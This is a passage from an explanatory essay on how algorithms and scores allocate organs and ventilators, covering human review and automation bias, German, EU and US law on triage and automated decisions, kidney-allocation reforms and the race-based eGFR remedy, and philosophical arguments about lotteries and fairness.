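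All eight rules would take kidneys off the list, and six of them concern sudden kidney injury in the donor. One applies to kidneys with a good quality score but very high creatinine. Surgeons have tended to refuse these kidneys, but recent studies of selected transplants suggest that they don't necessarily fail sooner. The researchers had told the agent to prioritize rules about creatinine, so it was likely to find several.

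Reversing such a rule could also backfire. The agent's evidence is about whether the kidney would work, but the program predicts whether anyone will accept it. If surgeons continue to refuse injured kidneys, keeping one on the list because it is medically sound will only leave it on ice for longer. Surgeons have to start accepting these kidneys before the rule can change.

### When people follow the machine

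Handing a case to a person helps only if that person makes their own judgement. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong, can prevent this. In *Automation bias*, a review of earlier studies, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) found that wrong advice from medical software made a wrong decision 26 per cent more likely.

Experienced people also follow a program's wrong advice, though less often. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with the help of what they believed was an AI system. Some of its suggestions were deliberately wrong, and the radiologists were free to disagree with any of them. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80 per cent of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced,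 the figures were 82 and 46 per cent.

Deferral avoids part of this problem, because a program that hands over a case without a recommendation gives the reviewer no answer to copy. But staff may stop looking at the other 93.5 per cent of cases. The phrase "a human in the loop" can also describe very different systems. Chappidi, Singh and Krauze (2026), in *Who Does What?*, reviewed 113 papers on decisions that people make with language models and found 17 ways of sharing the roles. When they tried these on real diagnostic cases, the choice of arrangement could change what the model recommended.

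### Do overrides improve decisions?

The best evidence comes from outside medicine, and it is mixed. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied American judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial and can override an algorithm's recommendation. Nine in ten judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the rest did better.

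Child-protection staff in Pennsylvania used a risk score to help decide which reports of neglect to investigate, and a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, although they could not see the correct one. They could compare the score with the caller's account and the family's records.

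People seem most useful when they have information the program lacks. For kidneys, this could be damage during surgery or a missed flight, neither of which the national data fully capture. Pollack and colleagues' program instead defers when similar kidneys in the past had mixed results or were few in number. A person who sees only the same facts may do no better than the program. And if a surgeon has just cut an artery of a kidney whose recorded data are excellent, the program will keep it on the list with high confidence. A good system should therefore hand over cases the program cannot settle, and also let staff stop the program when they know of a fact it lacks.

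People can also contribute before the program decides. In the study by Guan and colleagues, one of the best signs that a kidney would go unused was the number of hospitals that had refused it for more than five patients at once. A program given these early refusals but no biopsy results predicted slightly better than one given biopsy results but no refusals. The program could therefore use surgeons' doubts about a kidney without any one surgeon deciding whom to skip.

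### What a real review needs

A reviewer needs time to consider each kidney. Surgeons recovered 28,746 kidneys from adult donors in the second year that He and colleagues studied, so reviewing every one would mean about 79 decisions a day across the country. Reviewing 6.5 per cent would mean about five a day, and 21 per cent about 16. The program also has to hand over early enough for the reviewer to act. Guan and colleagues assumed that biopsy results arrive three hours after surgeons cut off the kidney's blood supply, and warn that it may be too late by then to start looking for a patient outside the list.

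The reviewer also needs the facts the program used, why it could not decide, and anything it could not take into account. The mammography results suggest that reviewers should write down their own view before they see a recommendation.

Staff can have too little power to override a program, or too much. British liver doctors could not override the score even when they thought it was wrong about a patient. American procurement staff could skip the list in practice, though HRSA holds that they had no right to. They also had a stake in the outcome, because the government judges their organisations partly by how many of the organs they recover are transplanted. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *“List Diving” Skips Top Candidates Awaiting Donor Kidneys* describes transplant centres that routinely pass over their own highest-ranked candidate for someone lower down, with little oversight.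 An override is easier to defend if the rules name who may use it and on what grounds, and if the kidney then goes to patients in a second published order instead of to a hospital that staff happen to call.

Finally, the reviewer has to record a reason that others can check. HRSA (2025) found that the share of organs skipped under the code "Other, specify" had grown substantially since 2021. Parajuli, Leverson and colleagues (2026) had no standardised data on why kidneys had been allocated out of sequence when they studied transplants at the University of Wisconsin in *Recipient Selection and Outcomes After Out‐of‐Sequence Kidney Allocation*. The records would also have to include failed rescues and overrides that the reviewer considered but rejected. Researchers could then randomly assign deferred kidneys to a person or a second program and count, for each method, how many kidneys reached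 a patient and how many people were skipped.

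## What does the law allow?

Federal rules govern organ allocation in the United States, so HRSA could tell procurement staff that they had no right to skip patients. Germany had no such rules for ventilators when Covid-19 arrived. Its Federal Constitutional Court later ordered lawmakers to address the subject, then struck down the law that the federal parliament passed.

### A duty to protect disabled patients

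In 2020 German hospitals relied on non-binding recommendations from DIVI, an association for intensive care and emergency medicine. These told doctors to choose the patients most likely to survive, and treated frailty and some illnesses as signs of a poor chance of survival. Nine people complained to the court that parliament had left them unprotected. Eight of them had physical impairments and feared that doctors would count their impairments against them.

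In its *Order of the First Senate of 16 December 2021* (2021), the Federal Constitutional Court agreed with the eight complainants. The constitution forbids disadvantaging anyone because of a disability, but parliament usually has wide freedom in choosing how to protect people from discrimination by others. Here the court found a specific duty to act, because patients could lose their lives and had no way to protect themselves. It cited experts who said medical staff often misjudge disabled people's quality of life. DIVI itself had warned that hospitals would often decide on the spot without clear criteria.

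Under the order, doctors may rank patients by their chance of surviving the present illness, which in the court's view does not measure what a life is worth. Ranking by long-term survival is different, because people whose disability shortens their life, or seems to, would regularly come last. A triage program that used years of life as its target variable would probably fail this test. So might a plan like Maryland's, which added points to a patient's score if another condition would probably kill them within a year.

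The judges thought a scale could help doctors decide quickly and treat patients alike, but they were worried about the frailty scale that DIVI mentioned, which its designers had developed for other purposes. Someone who lost both legs in an accident and needs help getting dressed might count as frail on such a scale, despite having a good chance of surviving pneumonia. Removing disability from a program's inputs would not prevent this if the frailty score remained.

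Parliament could choose the remedy. It could set criteria, require several people to decide, demand written records or improve training. The court said that respect for human dignity forbids weighing one life against another, but does not stop a law from setting criteria for scarce treatment.

### The statute of 2022

Parliament responded in December 2022 with section 5c of the Infection Protection Act. The Library of Congress' *Germany* explains that the section let doctors consider only a patient's current and short-term probability of survival, and required them to disregard disability, age and frailty. Two doctors with at least two years' experience in intensive care had to examine the patients independently and agree. If they disagreed, a third doctor joined them and the majority decided, according to Alpmann Schmidt's *Triage-Regelungen verfassungswidrig* (2026), a case note for law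 students. The rules covered every patient who needed the scarce treatment, including accident victims, but only if an infectious disease had helped cause the shortage.

The ban on considering age could have made predictions of short-term survival less accurate, since Hermsen and colleagues improved SOFA's predictions by adding age.

The statute also banned taking treatment away from one patient to give it to another, which German lawyers call ex-post triage. Suppose a patient with a 20 per cent chance of survival gets the last ventilator on Monday, and one with a 70 per cent chance arrives on Tuesday. If both had arrived on Monday, the second patient would have got the ventilator. Under the ban the first patient keeps it, so order of arrival matters again, which Persad and colleagues thought unfair. The ban would have stopped a hospital from letting a program reassign ventilators every hour.

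Doctors could presumably still have consulted a program's prediction of survival, but the program could not have made the decision, because two people had to examine the patients and agree.

### Why the court struck it down

Fourteen doctors challenged the statute together with the Marburger Bund, a doctors' union. The court declared section 5c void on 23 September 2025 and published its decision on 4 November. It found the section incompatible with the constitution's guarantee of occupational freedom, according to the operative wording in the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025).

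This guarantee includes doctors' freedom to decide whether and how to treat a patient, by the standards of their profession and without outside instructions. Section 5c interfered with that freedom by setting rules for how they choose. The state may limit occupational freedom only through a valid law, and the court held that the federation had no power to pass this one.

Germany's constitution lets the federation legislate on measures against infectious diseases. The court read this to mean measures that contain or prevent a disease, such as vaccination and hygiene. A triage rule instead deals with a shortage that the epidemic has already caused. The federation could not rely on its power over civil law either, because the statute also applied to unconscious patients who had made no contract with the hospital. The court saw no reason why the 16 states could not write their own rules, even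 if a single national rule might be convenient. Two of the eight judges dissented.

The court decided who had the power to legislate, but not whether the criterion or the ban on ex-post triage was acceptable. It also rejected the doctors' claim that the statute violated their freedom of conscience, because they had described their work in general terms rather than specific decisions. Some doctors read the decision as a broader victory than it was. *Besser spät als nie* (2025), an editorial in the Hessisches Ärzteblatt, concludes that a law can never regulate triage, because each case needs its own careful decision.

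A law that made a program's ranking binding would also tell doctors whom to treat, so it would presumably need the same justification, and it would have to come from a legislature with the power to pass it. A score that doctors were free to ignore would interfere much less.

### What the states have done since

The federal triage rule no longer binds German doctors, according to the law firm Heuking's *Federal Constitutional Court overturns triage regulation of the Infection Protection Act* (2025). But the court's 2021 order still stands, so Germany must protect disabled patients even though it has no federal triage law that does so. Two days after the court published its decision overturning the rule, the federal and state disability commissioners called for quick and uniform state laws in a position paper published by Bavaria's commissioner (Behindertenbeauftragter Bayern, 2025).

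The states have moved slowly. In a written question in Berlin's parliament, *Triage-Regelungen des Infektionsschutzgesetzes für verfassungswidrig erklärt*, Wahlen (2025) asked the city's government what it planned. The government replied in December 2025 that all 16 states needed the same rules and were discussing a joint approach, but gave no timetable. The state health ministers still had "a uniform approach to triage rules" on their agenda when they met in June 2026 (Gesundheitsministerkonferenz, *Öffentliche Ergebnisniederschrift*, 2026).

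In April 2026 the German Disability Council, an alliance of disability organisations, set out its demands in the *Positionspapier des Deutschen Behindertenrats zur Umsetzung der Triage-Beschlüsse des Bundesverfassungsgerichts*. It wants the states to keep the short-term survival criterion and the ban on ex-post triage, and to forbid frailty scales. It also says that once several patients have a real chance of surviving intensive care, nobody may compare their chances. That would rule out ranking these patients by any survival score, however accurate. The council proposes no other way to choose between them in the paper, though a lottery would fit its demands.

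### The hijacked plane

The 2021 order's statement that nobody may weigh life against life refers to an earlier case about hijacked aircraft. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Germany passed a law that let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down a plane if hijackers were about to use it to kill people. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006) struck down the law.

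The judges held that the state would treat innocent passengers and crew as "mere objects" if it killed them to save others. They rejected several attempts to justify this:

- The passengers would die soon anyway. The court answered that life and dignity have the same protection however long a person has left.
- People who board a plane accept the risk. The court called this an unrealistic fiction.
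- The state must protect the people on the ground. The court accepted this duty, but said the state may fulfil it only by constitutional means.

The court also doubted that anyone on the ground could know enough in time, because messages from the cabin might be wrong and the situation on board could change within seconds. It saw no violation of dignity in shooting down an unmanned plane, or one carrying only the attackers, who could save themselves by giving up. But the whole provision was void because the federation had lacked the power to pass it, as was also the case with the triage rules 19 years later.

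A machine with better information might resolve the court's concern about uncertainty, but not its objection to treating people as objects. That objection is also broader than the doctrine of double effect. The court held that the state would be using the passengers even though the pilot who shoots down the plane does not need them to die and would be glad if they survived.

The judgment could matter for driverless cars. A law requiring a car to swerve into a pedestrian to save five passengers would allow in advance the killing of an uninvolved person, much like the aviation law. Germany's provision on crashes leaves open whether the number of people at risk may count, but the judgment gives reason to doubt that it may in such a case. The judges did not decide whether someone who ordered the shooting without legal permission would be guilty of a crime, so a court could still excuse a driver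 who swerves in panic.

The judgment is less relevant to deciding who gets an available ventilator, since withholding one is not killing and the court's 2021 order allows criteria for such choices. Taking a ventilator away from a patient would be closer to the plane case, but the court has not decided whether a law could permit it.

### When a score counts as a decision

The European Union regulates automated decisions, though it has no law on who should get a ventilator or an organ. Since 2018, its General Data Protection Regulation has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them, which surely include dying for lack of treatment.

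The right has exceptions. An automated decision is allowed if it is necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises it and provides safeguards. A decision that uses health data is allowed only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. Consent is a weak basis for allocating organs, since a patient who refuses the program may have no other way to get one. A government that wants fully automatic allocation would therefore do better to pass a law.

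The word "solely" matters because a hospital could ask a doctor to approve every result and claim that a person had decided. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice limited this defence in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA had calculated how likely a woman was to repay her debts, and a lender had refused her a loan. The agency argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the number is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

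The court wanted to ensure that applicants could get an explanation. If only the lender counted as making a decision, applicants would have to ask the lender, which might not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Sarah Meredith had a similar problem when her liver doctors could not explain the score that determined her place in line.

The same reasoning could apply to a hospital whose doctors almost always accept a program's ranking. The ruling does not establish how often doctors would have to disagree with the program, and it was about loans, so another court might treat medicine differently. A procedure like Germany's, in which two doctors examined each patient independently, would be much safer legally than having a doctor sign the program's list.

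Britain kept its own version of the right after leaving the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed it for most personal data but kept stricter conditions for health data.

### The AI Act and emergency triage

The high-risk uses of AI listed in the EU's AI Act of 2024 include sorting emergency patients by priority, assessing emergency calls, and deciding which calls get an ambulance or fire engine first. High-risk systems are legal, but the companies that supply them and the organisations that use them have extra duties.

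Suppliers must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep records and design the system so that people can oversee it. Those people must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, set aside its output and stop the system. A hospital must assign oversight to staff with the training and authority to do it. A public hospital must also assess how the system might affect people's rights before using it.

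None of this requires a person to make each decision. A program could rank emergency patients by default, as long as a qualified person could step in. Giving a doctor the power to override the ranking might formally satisfy the law, even if the doctor has no time to use that power.

These duties are not yet in force. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments passed in 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses. For AI that forms part of a regulated product, such as some medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028.

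The Act's outright bans have applied since February 2025. One covers social scoring, which means rating people by their behaviour or personal traits over time and then treating them badly in an unrelated setting, or out of proportion to what they did. An AI system that ranked dialysis patients by church work and net worth, as the Seattle committee did by hand, might well violate this ban. A prediction that a patient will drink again is easier to defend, because it bears on whether the new liver will survive.

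### American rules on discrimination

American federal law gives people no general right to a human decision. Its main test is whether a tool discriminates. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule applies this to "patient care decision support tools", which include paper flowcharts and simple formulas as well as AI. Since May 2025 hospitals have had to make reasonable efforts to find tools that use any of these characteristics as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using those tools.

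A search for such inputs would miss some of the errors described earlier. SOFA does not use race, but it overestimated Black patients' risk of death, partly because of how it treats creatinine. The general ban on discrimination still applies to a hospital that uses SOFA, but the duty to search might not lead it to the problem. The rule does not forbid such inputs outright, so a hospital can keep using a formula that has a good reason for them. MELD 3.0, for example, uses sex to give women extra points that correct a disadvantage.

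Under another federal rule from 2024, hospitals that receive federal money may not deny treatment because of a belief that a disabled person's life is worth less, or use a measure that gives less value to extending that life. This resembles the German order of 2021, though the American rule is already in force.

The transplant network has sometimes acted without waiting for a court. In 2022 it banned a formula that had delayed the start of Black patients' waiting time by making their kidneys appear healthier than they were. It then required hospitals to find the affected patients and apply to restore their lost waiting time.

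### Coverage denials

Several American states require a human decision, but only when an insurer refuses to pay. Since January 2025, California has allowed only a licensed doctor or another qualified health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary, although an insurer may use AI to help with the review. Texas and Maryland passed similar limits in 2025. Arizona's law, which took effect in July 2026, also requires the insurer's medical director to use independent judgement and not rely solely on a recommendation from another source. This at least addresses the danger that a doctor will simply accept whatever the program suggests.

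These laws apply to insurers' decisions, which come before allocation. If an insurer refuses to pay for a transplant, the patient may never join the waiting list, and in these states a person has to make that refusal. The laws do not require a person to rank the patients already on the list. This may be partly because an insurer saves money by refusing, whereas the transplant network gives the organ to another patient.

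### Do these rules cover organ scores?

Organ allocation often has laws of its own. American regulations require the network's policies to rest on sound medical judgement, make the best use of organs and avoid wasting them. The regulations also protect a hospital's right to decline an organ it is offered. Germany's Transplantation Act requires rules based on medical knowledge, particularly urgency and the chance of success. The court's 2025 decision does not threaten that act, because the German constitution explicitly gives the federation power over organ transplants.

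The more general rules fit organ scores less neatly.

| Rule | What it bans or regulates | Does it cover organ scores? |
|---|---|---|
| German triage order of 2021 | Requires a law to protect disabled people when intensive care is scarce | Not directly, though the constitutional ban on discrimination still applies |
| EU data protection law | Bans solely automated decisions with serious effects, with exceptions | Probably, if offers follow the score |
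| EU AI Act | Bans social scoring and regulates emergency triage and dispatch | Unclear |
| US rules on clinical tools | Ban discrimination and require hospitals to check certain inputs | Probably, when hospitals use the score for clinical decisions |
| US state laws on coverage | Ban denials by AI alone | No |

Although a surgeon can decline a liver, patients further down the list may get no offer without any person having considered them. By the reasoning in the SCHUFA case, the ranking could itself count as an automated decision about those patients under EU data protection law. It would still be lawful if a national law authorised it with proper safeguards.

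The AI Act is harder to apply for two reasons. First, a waiting list for livers is not obviously emergency triage, though another entry on the high-risk list covers AI that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential services, including health care. Second, the Act excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people. That would exclude a program that ranks patients by waiting time, but clearly not a language model that picks a patient. The status of scores such as MELD is less clear, because people wrote the formula but statisticians derived its weights from data.

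None of the general laws specifies whether a program should favour the sickest patient, the youngest or the one who will benefit most. They restrict some criteria, especially those that disadvantage disabled people, and leave the other choices to whoever writes the allocation rule.

These laws also barely address a doctor who privately asks a chatbot which of two patients should get a kidney. If a hospital adopted a general-purpose chatbot for emergency triage, the AI Act would treat the hospital as the chatbot's supplier and give it all of a supplier's duties. One doctor's question on a phone is much harder to detect or regulate. The Act also exempts systems built solely for military use, so it would not cover a military program that chose between wounded soldiers. The Geneva Conventions would still apply to the army that used it.

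## Who should choose the rule, and how can patients challenge it?

The law lets whoever writes the allocation rule choose most of the criteria, so it matters who writes it and whether they have to listen to anyone. The American transplant network must give at least a quarter of its Board seats to people who need, have received or have donated an organ, and to their families. Patients also took part in a ten-year argument over how to allocate kidneys, which David Robinson, who studies how institutions govern software, recounts in *Voices in the Code* (2022).

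### Ten years to rewrite the kidney rules

By 2003 the network's rules often gave a young donor's kidney to an old patient who could not expect to live as long as the kidney would last. Young patients often got old kidneys and later needed a second transplant. The committee in charge first proposed giving each kidney to whoever would gain the most years of life from it.

In February 2007, hundreds of surgeons, nurses, patients and donors discussed the idea at an airport hotel in Dallas. In a talk for Data & Society, Robinson says the first speaker who was neither a doctor nor a PhD was Clive Grawe, a 54-year-old traffic engineer with polycystic kidney disease, an inherited illness that slowly destroys the kidneys. His daughters had it too. Because Grawe had taken good care of himself, he would need a transplant later in life, when the plan would give him lower priority.

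Giving priority to the young would never have helped Grawe, because he did not need a kidney when he was 25. His case is therefore awkward for the usual defence of that priority, which is that everyone who is old now was once young. A defender could reply that Grawe had healthy years that a 25-year-old with kidney failure has not had.

A separate organisation, the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients, simulated the plan and found that it would have tripled the share of transplants going to people in their twenties and cut the share going to people over 50 by about half. The committees then rejected it. In the Russell Sage Foundation's *RSF Author David G. Robinson Discusses His New Book*, Robinson adds that the plan would have penalised people who had lacked good medical care, because they tend to reach kidney failure in worse health.

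The next plan would have given the best 20 per cent of kidneys to the patients with the longest life expectancy, and the rest to patients within 15 years of the donor's age. According to Stanford HAI's *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020), the federal government objected that such explicit use of age broke the Age Discrimination Act. The final version, which took effect on 4 December 2014, kept the rule for the best 20 per cent and allocated the other kidneys mostly by waiting time. It also began counting waiting time from a patient's first day of dialysis, even if a hospital had not listed the patient until years later.

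The rules still use age, which was apparently easier to defend as part of a prediction than as a separate rule. Age is a large part of the score that predicts how long a patient will live after a transplant, and adults over 55 are effectively excluded from the best kidneys, as Butler, Perkins and colleagues (2019) point out in *Burden of excess mortality after implementation of the new kidney allocation system*.

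Robinson does not think the participants reached a consensus. Some were worn down until they could accept a compromise they had helped to make. But he also thinks the debate changed people's minds about what was reasonable, which a survey that infers weights from people's choices between patients cannot do. He concedes that the patients who attend a weekday evening meeting are likely to be those with the most time and the best care. Narayanan and colleagues admire the process but note that a far worse system stayed in place throughout.

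Robinson read thousands of pages of records and found hardly any debate about the effect of geography. Yet the country was divided into donation areas, and where patients lived affected their chance of a kidney more than their age, education or ethnicity did. In November 2017 Miriam Holman, a New Yorker who urgently needed a lung, sued because lungs from nearby New Jersey went first to patients there. Under pressure from the court, the network took less than a week to replace the lung areas with circles around donor hospitals. A group also challenged the later kidney rules in court, but withdrew after an appeal court found in November 2021 that it would probably lose, according to UNOS's *Lawsuit challenging kidney allocation policy is dismissed*.

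### What the new rules did

Butler and colleagues compared 20,345 adults who received kidneys in the two years before the reform with 4,605 who received them between May and September 2015.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients who were Black | 32.0% | 36.4% |
| Recipients aged 18 to 45 | 24.7% | 32.1% |
| Recipients aged 66 or over | 19.8% | 16.5% |
| Recipients with antibodies against at least 99% of donors | 2.4% | 12.7% |
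| Recipients aged 18 to 45 who got one of the best fifth of kidneys | 25.7% | 46.7% |
| Recipients aged 56 to 65 who got one | 16.7% | 7.3% |
| Deaths within two years, recipients aged 46 to 55 | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| Deaths within two years, recipients aged 56 to 65 | 6.1% | 8.3% |

The reform helped the patients it was meant to help. Before it, patients with antibodies against almost every donor waited a median of more than 19 years. The *Canadian Highly Sensitized Patient Program Report* puts their median wait in the United States after the reform at 3.2 years. Counting waiting time from the start of dialysis helped patients whom doctors had referred late, many of them Black. Robinson reports that the racial gap in transplant rates narrowed greatly.

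Some of this seems to have left middle-aged recipients worse off. Their risk of dying within two years was still 35 to 38 per cent higher after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients and donors, including time on dialysis. The risk did not change significantly for the youngest or the oldest. These are early results from five months of transplants, and two years is too short to show whether young people given long-lasting kidneys avoid needing another, which is the main benefit expected from matching. Still, people in Dallas had not debated whether to make transplants riskier for patients in their fifties.

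### A formula that treated Black patients as healthier

The new rules also used a number that hospitals calculated with a biased formula. Patients can start collecting waiting time before they need dialysis if their estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), a measure of how fast the kidneys clean the blood, is 20 or lower. Laboratories calculate eGFR from creatinine in the blood. In 1999 researchers changed a common equation so that it gave Black patients a higher eGFR than other patients with the same blood test result. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) reports that the researchers relied on a few studies with small numbers of Black patients and on a false theory about creatinine.

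According to a lawsuit described in Bloomberg Law's *Racial Discrimination in Organ Transplants Alleged in Lawsuit* (2023), the increase is 16 to 18 per cent. A 16 per cent increase raises a patient's result from 18 to 20.9. This is just above the limit, so the patient collects no waiting time, while a white patient with the same blood test does.

The network banned such formulas from 27 July 2022. In December its Board voted unanimously to restore the waiting time patients had lost. OPTN's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations* sets out what every kidney programme had to do by 3 January 2024: search its list for affected Black patients, apply to correct their waiting time, write to all its kidney candidates before and after the search, and certify that it had done so. The network could refer non-compliant programmes to a disciplinary committee.

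More than 21,000 patients had waiting time restored, a median of 1.7 years each, and 7,484 of them had received a kidney by June 2025. According to HealthDay's *Wait time modification policy tied to increase in kidney transplants* (2026), Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues analysed 181,314 transplant candidates. They found that the transplant rate for Black patients rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings just after the policy began and then levelled off. The rate for other patients did not change significantly, which is reassuring, but the total number of transplants was growing, so other patients might have received somewhat more kidneys without the policy. If so, they lost an advantage that the biased formula had given them.

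The network's own monitoring is consistent with this. Li (2024), in *2 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report*, found that the chance of receiving a deceased donor's kidney within a year of listing rose from 23.7 to 26.9 per cent for Black patients and from 20.6 to 21.8 per cent for white patients. Deaths on the waiting list fell among Black patients, but they also fell in every other group, so the new formula may not be the reason.

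Fewer than a third of Black candidates got any waiting time back. Some had not seen a doctor about their kidneys before the organs failed, so they had no early test to correct. Others had been tested, but nobody could find the results. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* reported that of 274 eligible patients at one hospital, 109 got time back and 104 lacked the necessary laboratory records. A remedy that depends on old records works best for people who had regular care, but poor access to care was part of the original harm.

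It is also unclear who should answer for that harm. Anthony Randall, a Black patient who had waited more than five years, sued UNOS and his hospital in April 2023, and Offner (2025) lists two similar suits. UNOS has argued that its policy was "silent" on how hospitals calculated the number, according to Law360's *Organ Network Says Kidney Race Bias Claims Can't Proceed*. Daily Journal's *Judge weighs class status in race-based kidney scoring suit* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a federal judge was considering whether Randall's case could go ahead on behalf of thousands of patients. A committee that puts a threshold in its rule should at least have to check how hospitals calculate the number.

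The network later found that another formula, its kidney quality score, used race. The score had rated kidneys from Black donors as worse, and the network removed race from it in October 2024, as He and colleagues note.

### Conditions for a fair procedure

The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin doubted that people would ever agree on principles for rationing health care. In *Limits to Health Care* (1997) and later work, they asked instead what procedure would give people who are denied care good reason to accept the decision. They were writing about insurers and health services that refuse to pay for treatments, but their four conditions for such a procedure also apply to a computed score.

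| Condition | What Daniels and Sabin require | What it could mean for a score |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Decisions and the reasons for them are public | Publish the formula, the target variable, the reasons for both and the expected effect on each group |
| Relevance | Fair-minded people can accept the reasons as relevant | Defend every input and weight, and the period over which the score counts survival |
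| Appeal and revision | People can challenge a decision, and new evidence can change the policy | Let patients correct their data, ask for an exception and contest the formula |
| Enforcement | Somebody makes sure that the other three conditions are met | Give an outside body the power to inspect the system and order changes |

A published formula can still be hard to understand. Robinson says the kidney network discloses as much as anyone could want, but the rules run to pages of formulas built on other formulas. Patients could argue about the life-years plan because the registry had turned it into a chart of who would get kidneys at each age. An individual patient needs a tool that applies the formula to their own case, such as the web calculator that showed Sarah Meredith how her age affected her liver score.

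The British liver score also did badly on relevance. A shortage of data explains its five-year limit, but a 30-year-old could not accept that as a reason for ranking below a 65-year-old. To meet the condition on revision, the designers would have had to do more than give people a chance to comment. They would have had to answer the patient group that objected to the limit, and return to the objection when results came in.

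An appeal must also come in time to help. A patient who waits months for a liver has time to ask a panel to review the case, and the American liver network has such a panel. For a ventilator, a hospital could quickly check whether someone entered the wrong age or blood test result, but the patient could die before a full hearing ended. People need a chance to object to the rule itself before an epidemic, and somebody has to review the decisions afterward.

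Critics have long complained that the conditions are too weak to settle hard cases. Fair-minded people can accept both "most years of life" and "longest wait" as relevant reasons, and the conditions don't establish how to choose between them, so that still takes a vote or a compromise. A committee can also satisfy all four conditions and still adopt a bad rule. But the race adjustment might not have lasted two decades if someone had been required to explain it to Black patients and hear their reply.

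### When to draw lots

Some philosophers think that in some cases no committee should choose. In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), John Taurek imagined having a drug that could save either one person who needed all of it or five people who each needed a fifth. He would toss a coin. He reasoned that each of the six could lose only their own life and nobody would suffer the loss of five, so the five deaths would not be worse than the one, except to somebody who cared about those particular people.

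John Broome defended lotteries on different grounds in *Fairness* (1990). He argued that when several people have equally strong claims to something, fairness requires satisfying those claims equally. If two patients need the same kidney, the only way to do that is to give it to neither, so the nearest substitute is to give each an equal chance. Unlike Taurek, Broome thought other considerations can outweigh fairness, so a hospital could be right to save more people even if it treats someone unfairly.

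The best-known reply to Taurek comes from Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon. Suppose a rescuer can save either of two strangers and tosses a coin. Then a third stranger appears, whom the rescuer could save along with the second. If the rescuer still tosses a coin, the third person has made no difference to what the rescuer does, though their life matters as much as the others. Taurek's defenders answer that the rescuer does take the third person into account, by giving them the same chance as everyone else.

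A ventilator that is free for two weeks could be used to save either one patient who needs it for both weeks or two patients who need it for a week each. All three will die without it. Some philosophers propose a weighted lottery as a compromise, which gives each side a chance in proportion to its size.

| Method | Long-stay patient's chance | Each short-stay patient's chance | Average number saved |
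|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 1.5 |
| Weighted lottery | 33% | 67% | 1.67 |
| Save the greater number | 0% | 100% | 2 |

Over a hundred such cases, tossing a coin would save about 50 fewer lives than always saving the greater number. That is a lot of lives to lose for equal chances, and few hospitals would accept it.

A single kidney can save only one person, so lotteries for organs sacrifice much less. The difficulty is deciding when two claims are equal. In an interview with Marketplace, Robinson recalled a UNOS data scientist asking him how many decimal places the network should use in patients' scores. With enough decimal places, two patients almost never tie. A patient with 31.42 points then always ranks above one with 31.38, even if the prediction behind the score could easily be wrong by a whole point. Broome's argument supports rounding the score to what the data can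 justify and drawing lots between the patients who tie.

### When the better rule depends on the shortage

Hospitals usually treat the sickest patients first, but under emergency plans they are supposed to switch to those most likely to survive. In *Endogenous Inequality Aversion*, Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez (2026) ask how both rules could follow from a single standard.

A policy that switches between normal and crisis rules can contradict itself. Suppose a hospital has one ventilator, which would double a frail patient's chance of survival from 10 to 20 per cent or a stronger patient's from 50 to 100 per cent. In normal times the hospital treats the worse-off patient and measures success by the lowest chance of survival. In a crisis it aims for the highest average chance and measures success by that average. The policy defines a crisis as success below 40 per cent. If the hospital declares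 a crisis, it treats the stronger patient, and the average chance is 55 per cent, which is too high to count as a crisis. If it declares normal times, it treats the frail patient, and the lowest chance is 20 per cent, which is low enough to count as one.

Echenique and colleagues avoid this with a gradual standard, in which the worst-off patient counts for more as overall welfare rises. In their simplest version, welfare *v* is a number between 0 and 1 that satisfies

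*v* = (1 − *v*) × average chance of survival + *v* × lowest chance of survival

Because *v* is on both sides, the weight on the worst-off always fits the level of welfare that results. Solving for it gives

*v* = average ÷ (1 + average − lowest)

The table applies this to an invented hospital with 85 stronger and 15 frail patients, whose chances are the same as above.

| Ventilators | Who comes first | Expected survivors | Lowest chance | Welfare *v* |
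|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Frail patients | 68 | 20% | **0.459** |
| 60 | Stronger patients | 74 | 10% | 0.451 |
| 10 | Frail patients | 45 | 10% | 0.333 |
| 10 | Stronger patients | 49 | 10% | **0.353** |

With 60 ventilators the hospital can treat every frail patient, and under the standard it should. With ten, some frail patients would go untreated even if the hospital put them first, so putting them first would lead to more deaths without raising the lowest chance any patient has. In this example the better rule changes at 20 ventilators.

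The model makes the switch consistent but does not prove it right. With 60 ventilators, putting frail patients first means six fewer survivors, and many people would reject that. The result depends on how fast the weight on the worst-off rises, which somebody has to choose. The mathematics works equally well for the opposite standard, which protects the worst-off more as conditions get worse. Echenique and colleagues suggest that standard for early vaccination in a pandemic, and point to Indonesia, which directed scholarships to its poorest pupils during the financial crisis of 1997.

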